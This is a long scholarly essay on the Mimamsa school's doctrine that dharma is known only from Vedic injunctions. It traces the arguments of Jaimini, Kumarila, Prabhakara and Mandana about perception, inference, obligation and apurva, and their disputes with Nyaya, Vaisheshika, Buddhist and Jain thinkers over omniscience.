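# The Mimamsa claim that dharma is known only through the Veda

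## Mimamsa, the Veda and the Indian theory of knowledge

Mimamsa, which means "inquiry", is a school of Brahmanical philosophy that began as a discipline for interpreting the Veda, the tradition's oldest scriptures. Its members, the Mimamsakas, held that people learn dharma only from the commands of the Veda. Dharma is roughly what one ought to do for the sake of a good that nobody can observe. The Mimamsakas denied that observation or reasoning could reveal it, or that a sage could discover it for himself. They defended this position with a theory of knowledge that their rivals, including Buddhists who rejected the Veda altogether, spent centuries trying to refute.

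### The Veda and its commands

The Veda is a large collection of texts that teachers handed down by recitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila* dates their composition from about 1200 BCE to the early first millennium CE, and perhaps later. The older layers include the Samhitas, which are collections of mantras (verses and formulas that priests recite during a rite), and the Brahmanas, prose works on how to perform sacrifices and what they signify. The later Upanishads turn to the self and ultimate reality, and Mimamsa's sister school, Vedanta, is based on them. Mimamsa in the narrow sense concerns the earlier, ritual part, and above all its injunctions, which are sentences that tell someone to act. The standard example is "one who desires heaven should perform the agnihotra", an offering into the sacred fire.

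Such commands were hard to carry out. Keith, in *Karma Mimansa* (1921), argues that the texts alone could never have enabled a priest to perform a sacrifice. An oral tradition of practice must have accompanied them, and as that tradition grew obscure, priests turned to reasoning about the words. When the order of the mantras differed from the order of the corresponding actions in a Brahmana, the Mimamsakas followed the mantras, because priests recite them during the rite. If a Brahmana mentioned cooking the rice before husking it, they assumed that the cook should still husk it first. They also had to work out who should perform an act when the text named nobody, and how to complete a minor rite that the text only sketched. Keith finds such arguments in the law text of Apastamba, which he dates to no later than about the middle of the third century BCE.

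The Mimamsakas were something like lawyers of ritual before they were theorists of knowledge. Their work was to decide which sentence governed which act, so they would naturally have thought that duty comes from sentences.

### Jaimini and his commentators

The school's founding text is the Mimamsa Sutra, a collection of terse aphorisms that tradition attributes to Jaimini. Historians know almost nothing about him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Approximate Chronology of Indian Philosophers* puts him in the second century BCE, while the encyclopedia's article on Kumarila places him near the beginning of the first millennium CE. Keith thought the Sutra was composed no later than 200 CE and probably not much earlier.

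The work has twelve books and, on one count, 2,652 aphorisms, which fall into about 915 topics. Each topic has a fixed form: a subject, a doubt about it, a first view that the author means to reject, the reply, and the conclusion. The opening aphorism is only "Now, therefore, an enquiry into Dharma", but the commentators find a dispute behind it. One precept tells the student to study the Veda, and another tells him that once he has studied it, he should take the bath that ends his studentship. The first view is that he should bathe as soon as he has learned the text. The reply is that merely reading the text does not amount to studying it, so he must put off the bath and stay to inquire into dharma. The school's philosophical writing kept the habit of stating the opponent's view first, so a quotation from a Mimamsa text may well state a view that its author rejects.

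Shabara wrote the earliest complete surviving commentary on the Sutra around 400 CE. He quotes at length from a predecessor whom scholars call the Vrittikara, "the gloss-writer". In Keith's reading, the Sutra itself only denies that perception reveals dharma and names Vedic injunctions as the source, and the Vrittikara introduced the wider examination of knowledge and its varieties.

Kumarila Bhatta then wrote a commentary on Shabara's commentary, and most of the school's famous arguments are his or take their classic form from him. The philosophical part is the Shlokavarttika, a "critical commentary in verse" on the opening of Shabara's work. The longer Tantravarttika deals mostly with interpretation and with the standing of texts outside the Veda. The Tuptika, a set of notes, covers the remaining books. A fourth work, the Brihattika, is lost, though the Buddhist Shantarakshita (about 725–788)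 quoted large parts of it to answer them. Kumarila's commentators disagree about what he meant on some central points. The main commentators are Umveka (about 710), Parthasarathi Mishra (about 1075, or the tenth century on the encyclopedia's other chronology) and Sucarita Mishra (about 1120).

The school's other great commentator on Shabara was Prabhakara. Mimamsa's two branches, the Bhatta and the Prabhakara, are named after Kumarila Bhatta and him. Tradition makes Prabhakara the pupil of Kumarila, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates him to about 700. Keith thought Prabhakara came before Kumarila, because Kumarila criticises views that Prabhakara expresses, while Prabhakara never replies to Kumarila. He dated Prabhakara to about 600–650.

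Kumarila's date is disputed too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has him flourishing around 660. Yoshimizu (2020), in *Another Look at avinābhāva and niyama in Kumārila's Exegetical Works*, gives about 560–620 and rejects a third proposal of about 600–650. The underlying dispute is over whether Kumarila read the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakirti, Dharmakirti read him, or both. Erich Frauwallner proposed that Dharmakirti's first work already responds to the Shlokavarttika, and that Kumarila then refined his position in the Brihattika, drawing on Dharmakirti. Yoshimizu thinks only Dharmakirti borrowed. Dharmakirti used the idea Kumarila supposedly took from him, about what makes an inference sound, against the Mimamsa theory of language. Yoshimizu argues that if Kumarila had first met the idea in Dharmakirti's work, he would have found it too provocative to adopt.

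That is a reasonable guess about a man's temper, but it does not settle a date. Krasser, in *Dharmakīrti's and Kumārila's Refutations of the Existence of God*, called the chronological order of the two still controversial. Dharmakirti's own dates give little help. *Dharmakīrti (550-650)*, an entry in EAST, an online reference work on Indian and Tibetan epistemology, gives those years only as the outer limits of his life, because scholars have not settled a proposal to move him back to the middle of the sixth century. Kumarila's arguments read the same on any of these datings, but the dating affects whether he had Dharmakirti in mind or only Dharmakirti's predecessor Dignaga.

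### The opponents

Nyaya, a Brahmanical school devoted to logic and the theory of knowledge, accepted the Veda but held that its authority came from a trustworthy author. Its main figures here are Vatsyayana (fourth century), Uddyotakara (sixth) and Jayanta Bhatta (ninth or tenth). The Buddhists Dignaga (about 480–540) and Dharmakirti denied the Veda any special authority and accepted only perception and inference as ways of knowing. The Jains, who follow teachers they call Jinas, held that a person can become omniscient, and Keith reports that Kumarila attacked the Jain philosopher Samantabhadra's statement of this doctrine. The Charvakas were materialists who trusted only perception. They argued that inference needs a generalisation, and that nobody has observed every case a generalisation covers.

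### Means of knowledge

All these schools argued in a shared vocabulary, and its central term is *pramana*, a means of knowledge. Keating, in *Pramāṇa*, defines it as an instrument or practice that results in a true cognition, where a cognition is a single episode of awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* (2011) explains that a genuine means of knowledge never produces a false belief. If someone takes a rope for a snake, his experience therefore does not count as perception, and Indian authors call it a pseudo-perception. A lucky guess is true, but it is not knowledge because it did not arise in the right way. Whether someone knows something therefore depends on where the cognition came from, so a philosopher who claims to know about dharma has to name the source.

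The six candidates are perception, inference, testimony, comparison, presumption and non-apprehension. Testimony (*shabda*, literally "word") is the knowledge one gains from understanding a sentence. Comparison is how a traveller who has heard that a certain wild ox looks like a cow recognises the animal on meeting it in the forest. Presumption establishes what must be true for the known facts to be consistent. For example, if Devadatta is alive and not at home, he must be somewhere else. Non-apprehension gives knowledge of absences, such as the absence of a jar on the ground.

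| School | Perception | Inference | Testimony | Comparison | Presumption | Non-apprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charvaka | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Buddhist (Dignaga, Dharmakirti) | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Samkhya | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Nyaya | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mimamsa, Prabhakara branch | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mimamsa, Bhatta branch | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

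The New World Encyclopedia gives the counts for Nyaya and for Samkhya, another Brahmanical school, and Keith gives those for the two Mimamsa branches. Jain philosophers instead divide knowledge into direct and indirect, and place both inference and testimony under the indirect.

A "no" in the table usually means that a school explains the case through some other source, and seldom that it thinks nobody ever learns anything that way. In the case of the missing jar, for instance, the followers of Prabhakara say that we simply see the bare ground, and Nyaya says that we perceive the absence itself. The Buddhists likewise reduce testimony to the sources they already accept. This matters for dharma because the Mimamsakas argue by elimination, ruling out every source except language, and their argument works only if language is a source in its own right. If testimony is a kind of inference, then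 it can't give knowledge of dharma if inference can't.

### How an inference works

Indian logicians most often explain inference with the case of a man who sees smoke rising from a hill and concludes that there is fire on the hill, though he cannot see any flames. The hill is the subject of the inference, fire is what he infers, and smoke is the sign, or reason (*hetu*). His inference relies on the rule that wherever there is smoke there is fire. Logicians call this exceptionless relation pervasion (*vyapti*) and say that fire pervades smoke. His example is the kitchen, a familiar place where he has seen smoke and fire together.

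When Nyaya logicians want to convince someone else, they set out their reasoning in five steps: (1) there is fire on the hill; (2) because there is smoke on it; (3) wherever there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen; (4) this hill has smoke of that sort; (5) therefore there is fire on it.

Pervasion runs in one direction. In modern terms, for every place *x*, if *x* has smoke then *x* has fire, but the converse does not follow. A red-hot iron ball has fire but gives off no smoke, so a man who sees a glow on the hill cannot infer smoke from it. Similarly, in a passage of the Tantravarttika that Yoshimizu cites, Kumarila says that an effect is a good sign of its cause, but a cause is an unreliable sign of its effect, since some further condition may be missing. Not every pervasion in Kumarila joins an effect to its cause. Someone who knows that a thing is a *shimshapa*, a species of tree,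 knows that it is a tree, and someone who sees the constellation Krittika in the night sky knows that Rohini will soon appear.

The example of the kitchen is a necessary part of the inference. In a fragment of the lost Brihattika that Yoshimizu discusses, Kumarila says that it is not enough for the sign never to occur without the thing inferred. That condition alone would allow a sign that belongs only to the subject of the inference. Audibility is the textbook case. Only sounds are audible, so there is no other audible thing in which to check whether being audible goes with being eternal. The reasoner must know the pervasion before he infers, and to know it he needs an instance, apart from the case in dispute, where the sign and the thing inferred have occurred together.

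### The claim and its premises

The Mimamsa Sutra makes the claim about dharma in three aphorisms of its first chapter. Aphorism 1.1.2, as translated in *Meaning of Dharma*, defines dharma as "a desirable goal or result that is indicated by injunctive (Vedic) passages". According to *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 4*, Shabara and Kumarila take this good to be the Vedic sacrifices that lead to results such as heaven. Aphorism 1.1.4 says that perception arises when the senses are in contact with something that exists, and that it is no guide to dharma because it grasps only what is present. Aphorism 1.1.5 says that the connection between a word and its meaning is original, not a product of human agreement, and that injunction is the means of knowing dharma. Keith notes that it also cites an older teacher, Badarayana, for the view that injunctions have authority because they depend on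 nothing else.

With what the commentators added, the argument comes to this:

1. Dharma does not yet exist when someone needs to know it; it is something for people to bring about.
2. Perception grasps only what is present.
3. Inference depends on perception.
4. No person knows dharma unaided.
5. A sentence can convey what is not present.
6. The Veda has no author whose faults could spoil it.

Therefore the injunctions of the Veda, and they alone, make dharma known.

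The third premise comes from the Vrittikara rather than Jaimini. According to Keith, the Vrittikara extended what Jaimini had said of perception to inference, comparison, presumption and non-apprehension, on the ground that they all relate back to perception. The fourth premise is directed against the Buddha, the Jinas and anyone else whose followers say he saw for himself what people ought to do. The sixth is a stronger claim than that the Veda's author was reliable. *Philosophy and Vedic Exegesis in the Mimamsa* explains that the school held that the Veda has no author because it has no beginning in time, and that not even a god composed it.

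The six premises do not establish that the Veda's injunctions are true. The first four rule out rival sources of knowledge about dharma, and the last two remove reasons for distrusting the Veda. To justify believing the injunctions, the Mimamsakas rely on a general doctrine about knowledge called intrinsic validity, which holds that a cognition counts as knowledge by itself unless something defeats it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this doctrine is logically independent of anything the school says about the origin of the Veda. The doctrine by itself might show that a Mimamsaka is reasonable in trusting the injunctions, but it would do the same for any scripture that nobody has yet refuted. The claim that the Veda *alone* reveals dharma therefore needs the sixth premise as well.

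## What dharma means in the claim

Jaimini defines dharma in three Sanskrit words, *codana-lakshano 'rtho dharmah*. *Codana* is the Vedic injunction. *Artha* is something worth aiming at, so the word excludes rites that aim at harm, such as the Shyena, which a man performs to kill his enemy. *Lakshana*, literally a "mark", is harder to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates the phrase as a goal "defined by" Vedic injunction, while Hugo David, in *Action Theory and Scriptural Exegesis in Early Advaita-Vedānta (3)*, takes it to mean that people know dharma through injunctions. The word allows both readings. But if Jaimini was only defining a term, then "people know dharma only through the Veda" may be true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", and the Mimamsakas did not need their six premises.

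Shabara also explains dharma without mentioning the Veda, as what "connects a person with the highest good". He adds that dharma lies in the future, and later Mimamsakas regularly say that it is always "yet to be". They may have heaven in mind, which the sacrificer reaches only after death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that dharma always remains to be realised because the Vedic rites keep bringing a ritual world into being, a task nobody ever finishes.

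David finds Shabara ambiguous about whether the future thing is the sacrifice or its result. He also thinks that calling dharma future does not fully capture the idea. Tomorrow morning's agnihotra and the result of the next election are both in the future, but the agnihotra is something that somebody ought to do, whereas the election result is an event that will happen. People can sometimes infer future events, so if dharma were merely one of them, they might be able to infer it too. David finds no answer to this problem in Shabara.

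Some thinkers denied that dharma has yet to come into existence. The fifth-century grammarian Bhartrhari records the view that dharma always exists. On this view, rites such as the agnihotra reveal dharma and prompt it to give its reward, much as servants prompt a master for their pay.

### The act, its power and the obligation

In two verses of the Shlokavarttika that David discusses, Kumarila says that the substance offered in a sacrifice, the action and their qualities are all dharmas. The senses can grasp these things, but not what makes them dharmas, which is that they are means to the highest good. People learn that only from the Veda. This answers the objection that anyone who watches a sacrifice has seen dharma, and so knows it without the Veda. A bystander can't see that the sacrifice leads to heaven, and he can't wait to observe the result, because heaven comes after death.

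The word "dharma" could mean the visible act, the act's power to produce a good, or the obligation to perform it. Ordinary usage supports the first meaning, since people call a man who performs sacrifices *dharmika*, "righteous". Kumarila accepts that meaning, but counts the act as dharma only in relation to the later good it produces.

Mandana Mishra, an eighth-century Mimamsaka who mostly worked within Kumarila's branch, raised a difficulty about this relation. If it is a power in the sacrifice, it exists while the sacrifice is going on, and senses sharper than ordinary human ones might detect it. No sense, however sharp, could detect an obligation, which is much of the appeal of identifying dharma with the obligation. Kumarila's commentator Umveka found this idea so attractive that he dropped Kumarila's explanation while commenting on it. He replaced it with an obligation outside past,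 present and future, which is recognisably Prabhakara's view.

### What a command conveys

The two branches of Mimamsa disagree about how to read "one who desires heaven should sacrifice". An early teacher called Badari took it to mean that the sacrifice itself is what the man should accomplish. Jaimini took it to mean that he should bring about heaven by means of a sacrifice. Kumarila follows Jaimini, and Prabhakara is closer to Badari.

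Their disagreement has practical consequences. *Deontic Paradoxes in Mīmāṃsā Logics* (Van Berkel, Ciabattoni and colleagues, 2022) describes three classes of rite that the whole school recognised. A man must perform the *fixed* rites every day and the *occasional* rites whenever an occasion such as the birth of a son arises. He performs an *elective* rite, such as the Kariri to bring rain, only if he wants its result. For Kumarila, someone who wants rain and skips the Kariri goes without the rain but commits no fault. In his view, a man may not skip the fixed rites, because they lead to happiness, which every human being wants.

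Prabhakara held that a Vedic command obliges in every case. It conveys a *niyoga*, or "commandment", which is distinct from both the act and its result. The hearer is aware that he is bound to a task and, according to Mandana's report of the theory, is aware of this as directly as he is of pleasure. The sacrifice is both what the commandment requires of him and the means by which he fulfils it. The words "one who desires heaven" identify him as the person under the obligation, rather than giving him a reason to sacrifice. So once a man wants rain, the Kariri binds him as firmly as a daily rite does.

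Mandana tried to avoid treating obligation as a separate thing. In *Maṇḍana on sacrificial duties*, Freschi (2023) summarises his theory that to command someone to do an act is to state that the act is an instrument for realising one of that person's goals. The command about the Kariri then amounts to "the Kariri is an instrument for attaining rain". Mandana treats a prohibition as a warning that an act leads to bad karma, which is so undesirable that no benefit from the act could make up for it.

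Van Berkel and colleagues put the three theories into logical notation. With *k* for performing the Kariri and *d* for desiring rain, Prabhakara's command becomes O(*k*/*d*), "*k* is obligatory given *d*", where O is the same operator that covers the daily rites. Kumarila's theory needs a separate operator for elective rites, E(*k*/*d*). Two rites that exclude each other cannot both be obligatory under the same condition, but E requires only that the rite be possible, so on Kumarila's theory the Veda can offer a man two incompatible ways of getting what he wants. Mandana's logic has no basic operator for obligation and uses statements such as □(*k* → *rain*), "after every successful performance of the Kariri, it rains".

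Mandana reached his view by asking what could get a rational hearer to act, and rejecting the other candidates. One proposal was that an imperative is a verb without a tense, so that "Go!" is "he goes" without the reference to the present, and that merely mentioning an act incites people to do it. Mandana replied that the mere idea of a thing does not move anyone to act. A man who hears the word "pot" does not start doing something with a pot. Another proposal was that a command establishes a relation between the hearer and the act, as in "this is your task for today". On this view, the hearer acts because the statement would be false if he never did the task. Mandana answered, "Well then, let it be false!", because he saw no reason for the hearer to go to such trouble to make a sentence true.

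Mandana argued against Prabhakara that whatever has no place in past, present or future does not exist. On this view, a timeless commandment is like a flower growing in the sky, the stock Indian example of something unreal. Prabhakara's commentator Shalikanatha, writing around 900, replied that Mandana had refuted a position nobody held. On his reading, an obligation concerns something in the future, but the imperative leaves the time unexpressed. A defender of the timeless reading could also have answered that time itself exists without being located at any time.

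Mandana also objected that a command needs someone to issue it, while the Mimamsakas themselves say that nobody composed the Veda. The objection is strong if "commandment" has its everyday sense, as Mandana seems to have understood it. It is much weaker against Shalikanatha, who takes the commandment to be the obligation itself and not anybody's act of ordering.

Shalikanatha objected that knowing an act leads to something desirable is not enough to make anyone do it. Eating brings satisfaction, but nobody sets out to eat a meal he has already eaten. And if a palm reader foretells that a man will do something to his advantage, the man does not do it because of the prediction. According to *Mimamsa interpretation of Vedic Injunctions (Vidhi)*, the desire to act requires knowing both that the act is a means to a desired end and that one can accomplish it by one's own effort. The second condition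 answers the example of the meal, which cannot be eaten again, but it is a weaker answer to the example of the palm reader, since the man may well be able to do what was foretold.

### Apurva, the unseen link

Kumarila and Mandana both say that a sacrifice is a means to heaven, but the sacrificer may live for decades after the sacrifice ends before he gets his reward. They therefore have to explain how a sacrifice that no longer exists can produce that reward.

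Kumarila's solution relies on presumption, like the reasoning about the absent Devadatta. The Veda teaches that a sacrifice leads to heaven, but the sacrifice ends before heaven begins. Both can be true only if the sacrifice leaves behind something that lasts until the result appears. The Mimamsakas called this *apurva*, "not there before", and held that people have no other way of knowing about it. Shalikanatha instead uses the word for the obligation, which he says outlasts the action.

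This reasoning gives an outsider no evidence that sacrifices work. Only someone who already accepts the Veda's promise needs to explain the gap between a sacrifice and its later result, and a sceptic could just as well treat the gap as a reason to doubt the promise. The Mimamsakas can accept this, because they posit apurva to make the promise coherent for people who already believe it.

They still had to say where apurva is in the meantime. Shridhara, a tenth-century critic whose commentary appears in Jha (1915), *Padarthadharmasamgraha and Nyayakandali*, argues by elimination that it must be in the sacrificer's self. It cannot be in the action, which is over, or in heaven, which has not yet come about, and in an eternal substance such as the ether it would do the sacrificer no good. Kumarila accepted this location, saying that one should place a potency wherever its effects show it to be,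 even if that is in something other than the thing whose potency it is. Shridhara thought this incoherent, because one thing's potency cannot reside in another, and a potency of the action could not bring about the result once the action had perished. He thinks that what survives in the self is instead a new quality that the sacrifice caused, and that people should call this quality dharma.

### Dharma as a quality of the self

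Shridhara belonged to Vaisheshika, a Brahmanical school that sorted everything into categories such as substance, quality and action. Its founding text defines dharma, in the translation in *Vaisheshika-sutra with Commentary*, as that which produces "exaltation" and the supreme good. The definition does not mention injunctions.

Prashastapada, whose account of the Vaisheshika system Shridhara was explaining, says dharma is a quality of the self, like pleasure. It arises from contact between the self and the mind when a person acts with pure intentions, and it causes happiness and eventually liberation. It lasts until the person has enjoyed all the happiness it produces. Shridhara explains that dharma has no parts that a person could use up one at a time, so the whole of it must remain until the end, even if he enjoys the results for thousands of years.

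The Mimamsakas could point out that people call a man righteous for performing sacrifices, which suggests that the sacrifices are the dharma. Shridhara replies that this is a figure of speech. People also call sandal paste "heaven" when it gives them pleasure, though the word literally means the happiness.

Both schools believe in the sacrifice, in something imperceptible that it leaves behind, and in happiness later on. Their disagreement seems to be largely about which of these to call dharma, but the choice affects what people can know. If dharma is a quality that exists now in somebody's self, an exceptional person might perceive it, and Shridhara says that yogis do. He is much closer to the Mimamsakas about ordinary people, who he says should consult the Veda and the law books to find out what produces dharma.

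### Heaven, daily rites and farming

The agnihotra fits Kumarila's account well. One Vedic sentence prescribes curds for the offering, and since Kumarila counts substances among the dharmas, the curds are dharma too. Anyone can see the curds going into the fire, but no one would think that this leads to heaven without having learned it from a text.

The daily rites are harder to explain as a means to a good, because some of the commands for them name no reward. According to van Berkel and colleagues, Mimamsa thinkers usually read a general desire for happiness into these commands. Mandana said instead that the daily rites reduce a person's bad karma, and argued that every rational being wants this. The difficulty does not arise for Prabhakara, who held that the only condition for a daily rite is being alive, and that a living person must perform it regardless of what he wants.

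Freschi points out that Mandana also had to explain why the rules let a man perform a daily rite as well as he is able but require him to perform an elective rite exactly as prescribed. If both are instruments for getting a result, it is hard to see why carelessness should spoil only the elective one. It is also questionable whether there are results that people want every day. The rules also say that anyone who begins an elective rite must complete it, but Mandana's theory gives no clear reason for a man to carry on with the Kariri once he has stopped wanting rain. Prabhakara's theory suits these rules better, though it commits him to saying that merely wanting rain puts a man under an obligation.

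A farmer ploughs because anyone can see that ploughed fields yield grain, and he would plough even if there were no Veda. Shabara uses the example of a lamp to distinguish such actions from Vedic rites. Someone who wants light will light a lamp once if that is enough, and again if it is not, because he can see whether it is working. In a Vedic rite, he has to learn from the injunction whether an action helps.

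By this test ploughing is not dharma. Yet Prashastapada lists agriculture among the specific duties of the Vaishyas, the class of farmers and traders. In Jha's translation, Shridhara explains that only wealth from farming, herding and trade can properly support a Vaishya's religious duties. Kumarila's qualification can accommodate this. People can see the ploughing and the grain, but nobody can see that income from ploughing makes a Vaishya's sacrifice effective. He would need scripture to know that, so ploughing can be dharma in this respect even though it is otherwise ordinary work.

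### Whether the claim is true by definition

A Buddhist might object that the Mimamsakas make their claim true by definition. They define dharma as the good that Vedic injunctions make known, and then say that only Vedic injunctions make it known.

Kumarila gives the best reply in his two verses. He identifies dharma as a means to the highest good, a property that has nothing to do with the Veda. He then adds that people learn only from the Veda which things have this property. That is a claim about the world, and it would be false if someone had seen or worked out that a certain act leads to the highest good. This is why the Mimamsakas go on to argue about perception and inference. Their rivals can also accept his description of dharma as a means to the highest good, and the Vaisheshikas define it in much the same way.

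If dharma is whatever leads to the highest good, as the reply holds, then the word's meaning does not restrict it to Vedic rites. A Mimamsaka therefore cannot dismiss the Buddha's teaching as being about a different subject, and must instead show that the Buddha could not have known what he taught.

Prabhakara's account is more exposed to the complaint. In Parthasarathi's summary, which David translates, the commandment lies beyond all other means of knowledge and depends exclusively on injunctive language. If this is part of the definition of a commandment, the Buddhist can agree that only the Veda reveals commandments while denying that any exist. Prabhakara's followers could appeal to the hearer's immediate sense of being bound. But a teacher's order or a king's decree can also produce that sense, so it is no reason to think that the Veda's commands reveal something no other source could.

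## Perception, yogic insight and omniscience

Jaimini argues against perception on the ground that it grasps only what is present. This argument rests on the account of perception in aphorism 1.1.4. In *I See What I Should Do*, a translation of part of Jayanta's main work, the aphorism describes perception as awareness that arises from the "present and proper operation" of a person's senses.

This is not a very good definition of perception, because a man who mistakes mother-of-pearl for silver also has his eyes open and an object in front of him. Some Mimamsakas replied that "proper" operation means successful operation. Jayanta answers that nobody can observe whether an eye is working successfully. One has to judge this from the resulting cognition, and the aphorism does not say how. The Vrittikara, whom the translator calls Upavarsha, swapped two words so that the object of the awareness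 had to be the thing the senses were in contact with. Jayanta thinks this still includes the case of a man who sees a shape in the distance and wonders whether it is a post or a person. The shape is one of the two, so his senses are in contact with the right object, but he still doesn't know what it is.

Kumarila thought Jaimini was mainly reminding people of something they already accept about perception, rather than defining it, in order to draw a conclusion from it. Perception by its nature comes from the senses' contact with a present thing, so it grasps only what is present and cannot make dharma known. For Kumarila, awareness of absent things is more like longing or memory, which nobody counts as perception.

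"Not present" could mean that dharma lies in the future, as Shabara said, or that it lies outside time. Singh's *Jaina Concept of Omniscience* gives the second reading, in which dharma is not a material object and does not exist in time, so the senses have nothing to make contact with. On either reading, the ordinary senses cannot perceive dharma. But if a yogi were directly aware of dharma without any contact, the yogi might still know it, and Kumarila's argument would show only that "perception" is the wrong word for that awareness.

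Buddhists made this claim. Pecchia, in *Seeing as Cognizing*, describes the Buddha's knowledge as yogic perception, which differs from ordinary cognition and results from ascetic and meditative training. According to *Dissenting Yogis*, the Mimamsakas attacked yogic perception to undermine movements that based their authority on meditative experience.

### Kumarila against the omniscient teacher

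Kumarila attacks the idea of omniscience in verses 110–155 of the codana chapter, the part of the Shlokavarttika that comments on aphorism 1.1.2. Kataoka edited and translated the chapter in *Kumārila on Truth, Omniscience, and Killing* (2011). *Reverberations of Dharmakirti's Philosophy* calls the attack the first systematic one on omniscience by any known Brahmanical thinker, with the Buddha as its main target. The Buddhists argued that the Buddha's teaching is authoritative because an omniscient person composed it. Kataoka explains in *A Post-Kumārila Argument about Omniscience* that Kumarila questions each part of this claim in turn: what "all" means, whether anyone can know it, whether there is such a person, and whether he composed anything.

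Kumarila does not object to the idea that someone could know everything by using all six means of knowledge, since such a person would learn about dharma from the Veda like everybody else. He objects to the claim that perception alone could give someone this knowledge. In verse 112, he argues that if one means of knowledge could grasp everything, a person could see flavours with his eyes.

Kumarila next argues that nobody has observed anyone with such powers. An older version of this argument appears in *Mimansa Chapter Of Bhavyas Madhyamaka Hrdaya Karika*, where the Buddhist Bhavya reports opponents who said that no omniscient being exists because nobody perceives one, just as nobody perceives the son of a barren woman. Kumarila turns this into the general principle that people have always had the same means of knowledge as they have today, and that these have always revealed the same kinds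 of object.

Taber, in *Yoga and our Epistemic Predicament*, compares this with David Hume's view that a report of a miracle goes against all our experience and so undermines itself. Taber objects that this principle, taken strictly, would have made people dismiss the first reports of X-rays. The objection to the principle is fair, but it doesn't help the Buddhists much, because nobody else could look at what the Buddha saw, while anyone with the equipment could look at an X-ray photograph.

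Kumarila allows that some people have better senses than others, but in verse 114 he says that a faculty improves only within its own range. A man with excellent eyesight sees smaller or more distant things, but he still cannot hear colours. If dharma is outside the range of the senses, training them will not make it perceptible.

The Mimamsakas also argued that the Buddha was no more omniscient than any ordinary person, because he was a human being, he spoke, and he had sense organs. This inference is weak, because speaking and omniscience could be compatible even if no known speaker has been omniscient. Dharmakirti made the same criticism of a similar argument, that the Buddha must have had desires because he spoke. He said it relied merely on people not having seen a speaker without desires.

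Kumarila argues that even if an omniscient person existed, nobody could have recognised him. A contemporary of the Buddha would have had to be omniscient himself to check that the Buddha knew everything, so the Buddhists would need many omniscient people to confirm that one was. They could reply that a disciple can test some of a teacher's statements and trust him on the rest. In Taber's paraphrase, Kumarila answers that a man who is good at grammar may know no astronomy. And if we have to verify one of the Buddha's teachings before we believe it, we should presumably verify the others too.

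Kumarila then asks how such a person could have taught anything. According to verse 137, the Buddha had no desires and would have sat doing nothing, so the teaching must be somebody else's. The Buddhist replies that the Buddha works like a wish-granting gem, and that in his presence teachings come out of the walls. Yoshimizu, in *Kumārila on How to Denounce Buddhism as a Heresy*, traces this scene to a Mahayana scripture in which the Buddha never speaks after his awakening, though people around him hear him teach. Kumarila says that this may sound wonderful to the pious, but he has no confidence in teachings from a wall, because evil spirits might be speaking them to deceive people.

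Dharmakirti said that the Buddha taught out of compassion, which does not require selfish desire. Kataoka thinks this made Kumarila change his argument. In the later Brihattika, Kumarila says that someone who is contemplating the whole world cannot at the same time teach one particular thing, an objection that compassion does not answer. Yoshimizu finds the point about contemplation already in verse 137, and so sees no sign that Kumarila had read Dharmakirti. This is one reason Kataoka and Yoshimizu disagree about Kumarila's dates.

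Teachers said to be omniscient also contradict one another, and Kumarila took this as evidence against all of them. Singh gives the reply that commentators on the Veda contradict one another as well. The two cases are not quite alike, because commentators can disagree about a text without the text being wrong, but the Buddha and the Jina should have agreed about dharma if both perceived it directly.

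Yoshimizu points to a fragment of the Brihattika in which Kumarila accepts that the gods Brahma, Vishnu and Shiva are omniscient. If he meant this seriously, he objected only to human beings who claimed omniscience.

### The Jain proof

The Jains held that the soul can know things without using the senses. *Pravachansara* criticizes Kumarila for ignoring this and attacking omniscience as if it were sense perception on a larger scale. One of his objections is that an omniscient person would be dirty, since he would have to come into contact with dirty things. This objection does not apply to a soul that knows without contact, and neither does the argument about the range of each sense.

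Kumarila argues in verses 141–142 that the Jain position is circular. Jains believe that a soul can know minute and past things because their scripture says so, and they believe the scripture because such a soul taught it. Neither belief can support the other unless there is an independent reason to accept one of them.

Samantabhadra had tried to prove that an omniscient person exists. He argues, in Yoshimizu's translation, that minute, vanished and distant things "are perceptible to someone because they can be known through inference", like the fire on the mountain. A man in the valley infers the fire from its smoke, while a man on the mountain sees it. Samantabhadra generalises from this that whatever one person can infer, some person can perceive, and he concludes that someone must be omniscient. He identifies this person as Mahavira, the Jina he addresses in the verse, because Mahavira's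 words conflict with neither reason nor scripture.

The proof avoids the circle, at least until it appeals to scripture at the second stage. But even if the rule is true, it shows only that for every inferable thing there is somebody who perceives it, and these could all be different people. In symbols, with P(*y*, *x*) for "*y* perceives *x*", Samantabhadra has argued for ∀*x*∃*y* P(*y*, *x*) but needs ∃*y*∀*x* P(*y*, *x*). The rule also covers only things that people can infer, and the Mimamsakas deny that dharma is one of them.

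### Jayanta's defence of the sage

Since Nyaya rests the Veda's authority on its author, Jayanta had to hold that someone could perceive dharma. He wrote his defence of this view as a conversation between unnamed speakers, and the translation in *I See What I Should Do* assigns most of the Mimamsa lines to Kumarila. Some of these lines are Kumarila's own verses.

Jayanta begins by asking whose perception the Mimamsaka means. If he means that of ordinary people, nobody ever claimed that they could perceive dharma. If he means that of sages, he does not believe it exists, so his argument has no subject. The Mimamsaka replies that he is only drawing out what follows from his opponent's own beliefs: sages perceive, perception requires a present object, and so sages do not perceive dharma. Jayanta compares this to painting without a canvas. He also asks how anyone could know that every person's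 perception has this limit. Anyone who knew that, he argues, would be a sage himself and would have no good reason to dismiss other sages.

The joke does show that Kumarila has not checked everybody, but nobody has checked every fire either, and Jayanta still infers fire from smoke. The Mimamsaka tells him to stop joking and produce evidence.

Jayanta's evidence is that perception comes in degrees. Cats see in the dark, and in the epic *Ramayana* the vulture Sampati sees Rama's captive wife from a hundred miles away. Someone with the highest degree of perception would see subtle, hidden, distant, past and future things, and "sage" is just the name for such a person.

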